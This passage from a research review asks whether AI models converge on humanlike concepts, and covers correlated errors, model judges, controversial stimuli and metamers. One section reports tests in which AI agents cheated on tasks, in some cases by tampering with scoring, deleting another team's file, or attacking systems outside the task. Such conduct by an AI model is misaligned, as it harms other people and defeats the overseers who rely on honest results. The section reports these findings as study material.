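In the two-feature example, two developers who use weight decay both get 0 for (1, −1) instead of the correct answer, 1. If the second developer's examples have x2 = −x1 instead of x2 = x1, the second model's weights end near (½, −½) and it returns 1. The two models then disagree about (1, −1), which would alert the developers to a problem.

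### How much overlap matters

Researchers can test the objection by controlling how much models have in common. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied the overlap in models' training data and in their tasks. Both kinds of overlap made representations more similar, and the combination had the strongest effect. The mutual information between overlap and similarity, which is zero when the two are unrelated, was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks and 0.747 for both together. These figures rank the effects, but they don't show how much more similar two models become when they share, say, half their data.

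A later version of the work, *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* by Vu, Li and colleagues (2026), reaches a more cautious conclusion. It covers models from small classifiers to large language models and reports a positive association in many settings but not all. The evidence was clear for classifying images and text but weaker for generating language, which is more relevant to models that imitate people.

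The stronger effect of tasks fits Huh and colleagues' argument that additional tasks leave fewer workable representations. Even an experiment with no shared data would not fully answer the independence objection, though. Two halves of the web may share no documents, but the same population wrote both, with the same habits and omissions. In the two-feature example, models trained on datasets with no examples in common still make the same mistake if x1 = x2 in both datasets.

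Similarity can also depend on the inputs used to measure it. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, asked whether vision models that have similar representations on one set of images also have them on another. The training objective affected this consistency most. The pattern of similarities carried over better among models trained without labels than among image classifiers. Models with the same objective may therefore be alike more generally, but sharing an objective also makes them less independent.

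Vu and colleagues also tested a consequence of similarity using adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often very slightly, to make a network misclassify them. In vision models, alterations designed to fool one network were more likely to fool another if the two had similar representations. This is some of the more direct evidence for the second premise of the argument from convergence, because adversarial examples are unlike ordinary training images and the networks responded to them in similar ways. It is also a warning, because the networks shared an error. The result is an association, so another factor, such as overlapping data, could have produced both the similar representations and the similar errors.

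### A measure of shared mistakes

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. If two models are each right on 90 per cent of questions and their successes are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent. At 50 per cent accuracy, both will be right on only 25 per cent. Simple agreement therefore rises with accuracy even if the models' mistakes are unrelated.

An older measure, error consistency, corrects for accuracy but counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that fixes this:

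CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own output probabilities, averaged over questions. Chance agreement is the same quantity for two imaginary models that have the same accuracies but are otherwise unrelated, and that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and every question has m options, it is

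a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

CAPA is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree. Suppose that two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Each model gets 80 right, and there are 70 that both get right and 10 that both get wrong. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or about 0.65. The score then depends on what the models answer when both are wrong:

| Answers on the 10 questions that both get wrong | Observed agreement | Error consistency | CAPA |
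|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong option 8 times | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Always different wrong options | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers, because a model and its retrained descendant would share mistakes. More accurate models had higher CAPA scores, meaning their mistakes were more alike. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions. Using Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, did not seem to be enough to avoid the trend.

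This is evidence about behaviour, unlike the similarity scores, and it agrees with Huh and colleagues' prediction that better models are more alike. But a positive score does not show that shared training caused the shared mistakes. People who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options tempting, and one is often more tempting than the rest, so two models with nothing in common could both choose it.

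Mistakes in the answer key are another possible cause, and they matter more as models improve. Suppose 3 per cent of the listed answers are wrong and models otherwise make unrelated errors on four-option questions. Two models that each know 60 per cent of the correct answers would have a CAPA of 0.02. This would rise to 0.06 if they knew 75 per cent, and to 0.59 if they knew 98 per cent, because most of their apparent errors would then be correct answers marked wrong. The models in the study were well short of perfect on these tests, so this is unlikely to explain much of the trend, but it could make the same measurement badly misleading for today's best models.

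### The same wrong answers

Other researchers have found similar patterns with simpler measures. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, considered only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. They used answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
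|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same developer agreed more, but on Helm, accuracy mattered more than a shared developer. A regression predicted that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Having the same developer added only about 2 percentage points.

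One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Such high agreement is hard to explain if the models are unrelated, so models from different developers are not necessarily independent.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting wrong options. For each question, it estimates how often wrong answers from all the other models coincide, and uses this as the baseline for the pair under test. If all the other models choose wrong option B, two models that also choose it aren't counted as more alike. This method is a better test of whether two particular models are unusually alike, but it can't measure how many mistakes all models share, because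 the baseline subtracts them.

Forecasts of real events don't have the problem of tempting options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data left 414, on which the average correlation was 0.78. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range between human forecasters.

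If n models are equally good and every pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their predictions reduces random error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) models with independent errors. Three models are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones if ρ = 0.2, but only 1.2 if ρ = 0.77. At ρ = 0.77, adding more models hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.3.

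However, the correlation probably overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common. If an event with a true probability of 70 per cent happens, two perfect forecasters will both be 30 points too low, and their errors will match because the event was unpredictable. The comparison with people is also loose because the human range comes from earlier research on different questions.

Language models also resemble one another in open-ended writing, where there is no single right answer. Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than people's are. Models that imitate people can lose some of the variety in human behaviour even when each response looks human.

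### What comparing models can miss

When models make similar mistakes, they differ less, but their errors are also harder to detect. Suppose that two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions with four options, and that a developer compares their answers to find errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 19 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 0.33 per cent. Suppose instead that each model is wrong on half the questions that the other gets wrong, and that when both are wrong they choose the same option 60 per cent of the time. They then disagree on 12 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3 per cent. The models look more reliable, but their accuracy is unchanged and the comparison misses nine times as many errors.

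Shared mistakes can make a majority vote less accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each 80 per cent accurate and their errors were unrelated, a majority vote would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

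At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the questions had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7 per cent of the time. Still, the models were rarely all wrong on the same question. Comparing their answers would usually have shown that at least one was wrong, but not which one to trust.

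The problem is more serious when one model grades another's answers, a practice developers increasingly use. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found the same tendency with free-text answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, as right, compared with 67 per cent of answers from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 per cent.

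The favouritism extended beyond models from the judge's own family. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher marks to models with which they had a higher CAPA. Controlling for the models' accuracy weakened the relationship, but it remained significant for every judge, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned stronger models on answers from weaker ones, which can improve the stronger model if the weaker one has knowledge the stronger one lacks. The gains were larger on tasks where the two models' mistakes differed more. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Goel and colleagues note that these correlations don't establish causation, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without also making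 it worse.

Shared judgments also matter when many organisations rely on models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the figure is not a rate of unfair rejection. But when models share judgments, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is more likely to be rejected by the others.

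### Differences between current models

Despite these shared mistakes, current models behave very differently in some respects. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using.

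Across 20 models, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two models must therefore have behaved differently in at least 62 per cent of comparable runs. Google's own models also varied widely, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

These differences show that models trained on much the same web text can still behave differently. They aren't evidence of underspecification, though, because the models aren't equally good fits to one dataset. Unlike retrained copies, they differ in training as well as in their random choices.

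An earlier test found a narrower range. The UK's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Their cheating rates were between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Some models searched the internet for existing solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. The institute thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

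Someone who compared only those five models might have concluded that such behaviour was normal, since none stood out much. The institute could identify it as cheating because each task had explicit rules. Many unfamiliar situations have no such rules, so a fault that all the models share would be much harder to recognise there.

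## Whether models converge on human concepts

Models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. The argument from convergence needs its third premise, that what the models share is humanlike, to conclude that models trained to imitate people will keep acting as people would. Many quite different models match people fairly well on ordinary photographs and sentences, but much less well on inputs designed to expose differences that ordinary ones hide. Most of the evidence concerns vision, so it applies only indirectly to models that imitate text.

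### Colours and objects

Colour is one of the clearest cases in which models arrange concepts much as people do. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur near each other in images, and compared the result with language models' representations of colour words. Both roughly matched the arrangement people perceive, in which orange lies between red and yellow. This fits Huh and colleagues' derivation of representations from co-occurrence, especially as the language models had learned only from text.

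However, the match does not show that every observer would arrange colours this way, because the models' training data already reflects human vision. Cameras record red, green and blue light because the human eye has three types of colour receptor, and people wrote the text. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of bees, which see ultraviolet light but not red. A camera designed for bees would produce different statistics from the same flowers.

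To compare how models and people represent objects, researchers often use the odd-one-out task, in which people see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two. To get a model's answer, researchers calculate the similarity of each pair of pictures, usually as the inner product of their vectors. The model is most likely to choose the picture left out of the most similar pair. Its probability of choosing each picture is proportional to exp(S/T), where S is the similarity of the other two pictures and T sets how random the choices are. The largest dataset, THINGS, contains 4.7 million human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. People agree with one another only about two-thirds of the time, so even a perfect model could not predict individual choices much better than that. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling.

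Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected new judgements to find out which distinctions vision models get wrong. They compared the models' choices with the majority choice of the participants, before and after training the models to be more humanlike:

| Pictures shown | Original models | After human-aligned training | Agreement among people |
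|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different kinds of object | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Objects of the same kind | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Objects on either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

On broadly different objects, the weakest original model scored almost the same as guessing, which would give 33 per cent. These comparisons depend on abstract relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals although they look different. One image classifier instead placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. The models did best at category boundaries, which is close to what many of them were trained to do.

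The original models and people were also unsure about different cases. People take longer over difficult choices, but when the objects were broadly different, their response times barely correlated with the models' uncertainty (−0.01 to 0.18). Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Google models that handle text and images, chose about as well as the better vision models or slightly outperformed them. Learning from language had not closed the gap with people, although both Gemini models are much less capable than current ones.

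### Predicting brain activity

Brain recordings provide a comparison that does not depend on what people report. Huh and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks resemble brains, and suggest that both face similar tasks and data. The usual method is an encoding model:

1. A person reads sentences in a brain scanner, and a language model processes the same sentences.
2. Researchers fit a linear map that predicts activity at each point in the brain from the model's activations.
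3. They use the map to predict the activity for sentences they left out of the fitting.
4. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is the model's brain score.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of language models and brain scans, 22 of which used this method. It argued that if brains and models both approach a shared representation of reality, larger and more capable models should have higher brain scores.

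Several of the studies found that larger models have higher brain scores. Antonello and colleagues, for example, found that scores rise with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same amount. But larger models usually have longer vectors, which give the linear map more values to predict from. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed once they controlled for vector length.

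The trend may also have a limit. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, already had nearly the highest brain scores. Training on billions of words improved text prediction but not the match to brains. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) cites a similar finding, that brain scores rise with model size but level off around human-level linguistic competence.

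López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies support the prediction overall, although neither size nor accuracy at predicting text fully explains the match. Lin and colleagues' result weakens this conclusion because it leaves open how much of the trend is related to language. The models in these studies are also much weaker than today's best, so we don't know whether brain scores stay level or fall as models surpass people.

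Average similarity scores can hide which concepts models share with people. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared models with people on separate dimensions of meaning. Larger models' word ratings were closer to people's on most dimensions, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive). Larger models also matched brain activity better on most dimensions, but not on emotion or causality. The paper suggests that scale helps less with concepts that depend on feelings, social inference or seeing others as agents. Moral judgements about new cases often depend on these concepts.

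Human brains share a detailed arrangement of images. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used scans of eight people looking at photographs to build a separate vector space for each person. They then found rotations between the spaces without using any photographs that two people had both seen. On 515 new photographs, a vector translated from one person's space to another's was closest to the right photograph 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing.

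This result compares people with each other, but it sets a standard for a humanlike vision model. When the researchers used a vision model's space as the common space, they found the right photograph 44 to 48 per cent of the time. Part of the difference may come from how they built the spaces, because their own method looked for what stays constant when a person sees the same photograph again.

### How flexible fitting can pick the wrong model

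The linear map in an encoding model, like the adapter in model stitching, can change a representation a great deal. A good fit therefore shows that a model contains the information needed to predict people's responses, but not that it organises this information as people do. Suppose a vision model stores two numbers for each picture. The first indicates whether the picture shows an animal, and the second indicates its colour:

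| Picture | Original vector | Vector after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| Leaf | (−1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| Dog | (1, −3) | (3, −1) |

In the original vectors, the inner product is 8 for the lizard and the leaf, −8 for the lizard and the dog, and −10 for the leaf and the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. The fit multiplies each vector's first number by 3 and divides its second by 3, which changes the inner products to −8, 8 and −10. The leaf is now the odd one out, which is probably the answer most people would give. After fitting, nobody could tell this model from one that had prioritized animals all along.

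In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested how often such fits lead to the wrong model. They fitted 20 vision models to about 4.5 million human choices from THINGS. Several models came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than the others.

The researchers then used each fitted model to generate a set of choices with as much randomness as human choices have, and fitted all 20 models to each set from scratch. The model that had generated the choices should have predicted them best. With a few thousand choices, it did so less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for picking a model at random. With 100,000 choices, typical of smaller experiments, it did so less than 50 per cent of the time, and with 4.2 million, less than 80 per cent.

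A version of CLIP often fit the simulated choices best even when another model had produced them, and the models that fitting changed most were among the hardest to identify. Stricter limits on the fit made the right model easier to identify, but also made every model look less humanlike on average. Avitan and Golan simulated only choices about pictures, so the problem could be more or less severe with brain recordings. Real comparisons are also harder because the data come from a human brain, which is never one of the candidate models.

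More data of the same kind is therefore a poor remedy. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing inputs on which the models disagree.

### Controversial stimuli

A controversial stimulus is an input to which two models give clearly different answers. In the two-feature example, (1, −1) is controversial because one network returns x1 and the other returns x2. People's answers cannot match both models, so they are always evidence against at least one.

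Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed a way to produce such inputs for image classifiers. Suppose they want an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B as a 3. If A(7) is model A's probability that the image contains a 7, and so on, the image's score is

min { A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) }.

The score is high only if each model confidently classifies the image as its own digit and rules out the other digit. The researchers began with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the score was at least 0.75.

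In a test of nine models that recognize handwritten digits, 30 people rated how likely it was that each digit was present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. When both models in a pair had learned only to tell digits apart, the controversial images made for that pair usually looked meaningless to people, although each model confidently detected a digit. This happened even with a model that had also trained on images without digits.

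In both experiments, the model that best predicted people's ratings overall was not the one that predicted them best on ordinary images. In the first experiment, the best model overall was a generative one, which learns what images of each digit look like. On ordinary digits, it predicted ratings less well than the models that had learned only to tell digits apart. In the second experiment, which used small photographs of objects, no model reached the noise ceiling.

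#### Controversial sentences

The method also works for language. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked 100 English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across. They compared the answers with the probabilities that nine language models gave to the sentences:

| Pairs of sentences | How well the models predicted people's choices |
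|---|---|
| Random sentences from Reddit | No significant differences between models |
| Real sentences on which two models disagreed | Six of nine models significantly below the noise ceiling |
| Artificial sentences on which two models disagreed | Every model except GPT-2 significantly below the noise ceiling |
| A real sentence and an altered version that the model rated at least as probable | Every model below chance |

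For example, GPT-2 gave a much higher probability to "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" than to "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence. RoBERTa also rated the second sentence more probable, so comparing the two models would have revealed GPT-2's disagreement with people.

These experiments were designed to find each model's errors, so the error rates do not show how often the models would fail on text that people actually write. GPT-2 and the other eight models are also very old, and today's models would hardly make such crude mistakes. The more lasting result is that models that predicted people's responses equally well on random sentences differed widely on sentences chosen to separate them.

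Controversial stimuli cannot detect errors that all the models share, because they are inputs on which models disagree. They could therefore miss much of the models' error on Schröder and colleagues' reworded moral scenarios, where the models agreed more with one another than with people.

### Model metamers

Another test needs only one model at a time and uses metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same. For a network that stores only x1, (2, 2) and (2, −5) are metamers. If a network discards the same information as people do, its metamers should look or sound alike to people in the ways that matter for the task.

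*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested networks for vision and hearing. The researchers made metamers of natural images and sounds by adjusting random noise until its activations at one layer of a network matched those of the original (Athanasiadis and colleagues later used a similar method for their stricter stitching test). They checked that the network classified each metamer the same way as the original, then asked people to identify it.

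The researchers tested ten standard vision networks and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People could recognise metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell for deeper layers and was near chance for the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. The networks still classified these images correctly. Two speech networks gave a similar result when people tried to identify spoken words. People also struggled to recognise metamers from networks trained without labels and from networks trained to rely less on texture, another well-known difference between networks and people.

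Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify images altered to fool it, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though still harder than natural images. But resistance to such alterations did not explain the improvement, since people recognised one network's metamers much better than those of another network with about the same resistance.

Four of the first five vision networks were among the top 11 on a standard benchmark for predicting brain activity, yet people could not recognise their late-layer metamers. Across 26 vision models, scores on this benchmark had no statistically significant correlation with how recognisable the metamers were. This is understandable if the benchmark uses natural images, because the features that people rely on and the features that a network relies on usually occur together in such images, like x1 and x2 in the training data.

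Metamers are a severe test, and few people need a network to classify noise. Networks with more recognisable metamers were also no better at classifying more realistic unfamiliar images, such as distorted pictures, silhouettes or drawings (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17, neither significant). A network can therefore become more humanlike in what it ignores without performing better on unfamiliar inputs.

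People might also have metamers that nobody else would recognise. Feather and colleagues could not test this directly, because their method requires access to a system's internal activations. They argue that such metamers are avoidable, since several changes to the networks reduced them. *MAME* describes a way to use people's responses to guide the search for metamers, which could make the comparison between people and networks fairer.

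The metamers that people could not recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. People's accuracy closely followed that of the other networks across layers and models. Much of how each network differed from people was therefore specific to that network, which suggests that the features networks share might be the more humanlike ones.

### Whether the shared features are the human ones

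Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this suggestion on more than 200,000 directions in the representations of vision networks. They calculated how well other networks' activations predicted each direction, and how well the brain activity of eight people predicted it. Most directions were specific to one network and had little relation to brain activity. Brain activity best predicted the few directions that nearly all the networks shared.

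| What differed between the networks | Number of networks | Correlation between sharing and brain similarity | Correlation after controlling for size of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights | 20 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The last column matters because directions with large variation are easier to predict from any source. Controlling for this roughly halved the correlations. Untrained networks also shared some directions, but these resembled brain activity much less, so the humanlike directions came mostly from training.

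Chen and Bonner also found that they could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared directions with little effect on its measured similarity to the brain. Such scores may measure too little to show whether networks and brains have more in common. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that people share thousands of directions of brain activity, and that methods limited to the largest ones miss most of the information about what a person is seeing. A network could match people on the ten largest directions and still differ from them on the rest.

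#### What the shared features represent

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied what the shared features represent. They divided the similarity structure of each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions, each grouping certain pictures, such as those of animals or red things. They measured how consistently each dimension recurred in other models and asked people to label about a thousand of the dimensions.

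People could find no meaning in 78 per cent of the dimensions that models shared least, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared ones. About 80 per cent of the most shared dimensions grouped objects by concept, at least in part. The more shared half of a model's dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices slightly better than the less shared half (42 per cent against 37 per cent, where guessing would score 33 per cent). The more shared half was also better at predicting recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys.

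This is good evidence that vision models share some human concepts, but the overlap is partial. Even the most widely shared dimension scored only 0.54, where 1 would mean that every model had exactly the same dimension. Dimensions found in only one model also contributed as much to its similarity structure as the shared ones did. A readout can use these unshared dimensions, so they might still determine what the model does with an unusual picture.

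Mahner and colleagues found no relationship between how many dimensions a model shared and its size or accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that models become more alike as they improve. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) used different measures and reports the opposite pattern. Vision models that generalised better were more similar to one another, as were models that better matched human brain activity.

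Even if shared features are more humanlike on average, agreement between models on an unfamiliar picture may be of little use in predicting whether people would agree about it. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) measured how consistently different vision models represent each picture, and how consistently different people's brains do. The two measures had little correlation, even for brain areas involved in recognising objects.

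#### Language models

There is less evidence for language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied single units in 12 language models. For each unit in one model, they found the most similar unit in another and measured the correlation between the two on new sentences. They then rotated the first model's representation, which mixes its units but leaves all distances unchanged.

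Rotation lowered the average correlation between models from 0.27 to 0.25, and the correlation fell for every model compared. The correlation between units and points in the brain fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Units also matched linguistic features, such as grammaticality, better before rotation. Individual units therefore share something across models and with human brains that measures such as representational similarity analysis (RSA) cannot detect, because those measures depend only on distances. But the effects are small, and the study did not test whether the units that models share with one another are also the ones they share with people.

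Language models can also become more alike for reasons unrelated to human concepts. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories and found that their answers converged. In two model families, most of the shift towards the common answers happened during fine-tuning on example responses.

#### Why models and people overlap

Bosch and colleagues argue that systems develop similar representations where they face similar constraints, such as the same data, senses or goals, and different representations where their constraints differ. On this view, the differences between models and people are not just errors that will disappear as models approach a single best representation. A network that detects tumours and one that recognises dog breeds may have different representations that are each right for their own task.

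This explanation fits the results for vision better than the idea of a single shared endpoint does. Models and people overlap most on everyday objects, which both have to recognise, and differ on inputs that neither human experience nor model training prepared them to treat the same way. Researchers also add to the overlap by preferring humanlike tasks and designs, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their 162 models suit tasks that people find useful. If this explanation is right, we should not expect models to remain humanlike in situations where people draw on experiences or goals that the models lack.

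*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two models could also converge on a distinction that no human description adequately captures. Such convergence seems uncommon for pictures of everyday objects, since Mahner and colleagues found few widely shared dimensions that people could not interpret. But their method could have missed some, because it describes each model with only 50 dimensions and cannot recover features that overlap in more complicated ways.

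### Training models on human judgements

If the original models do not organise concepts as people do, developers can train them to. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this for vision models:

1. Fit a linear transformation to a large vision model so that it predicts human odd-one-out choices. The result is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher make choices about many new sets of three photographs from ImageNet.
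3. Fine-tune other vision models to reproduce the teacher's choices.

Flexible fitting suits this purpose because the teacher has to predict people's choices, not explain them. Afterwards, the models' choices about broadly different objects matched the majority human choice more often than individual people's choices did. The models' uncertainty also followed human response times much more closely than before, with correlations of about 0.5 on those objects. In the models' representations, the lizards moved away from the plants and towards other animals.

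The training also improved performance on other tasks. When the models had to learn each category from a single labelled picture, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also rose when the training and test pictures showed different subgroups of the same category. On photographs that tend to mislead classifiers but not people, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These results are some of the best evidence that a more humanlike representation can improve behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, although they cover only vision.

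However, some of the improvement may have come from copying a stronger model, because the students learned from a large vision model as well as from human choices. Performance on these tests is also only a partial measure of humanlike behaviour. In the study of metamers, networks that handled unfamiliar images better did not have more humanlike metamers.

Human-aligned training also made the models more similar to one another. Mahner and colleagues also found, in a separate analysis, that training on human similarity judgements increased how much a model shared with others in eight of nine cases. Developers can therefore produce humanlike convergence deliberately, without relying on scale.

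Results for language models are less encouraging. López-Cardona and colleagues review one study which found that training models to follow instructions raised their brain scores by 6 per cent on average, and another which found no significant benefit after controlling for model size. Meek and colleagues fine-tuned language models on moral reasoning or directly on brain scans, and neither method consistently improved brain scores or performance on moral reasoning.

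Training a model on human behaviour does not guarantee that it will match people's judgements. Centaur was trained on millions of human responses, but its judgements still differed from people's when Schröder and colleagues reworded moral scenarios.
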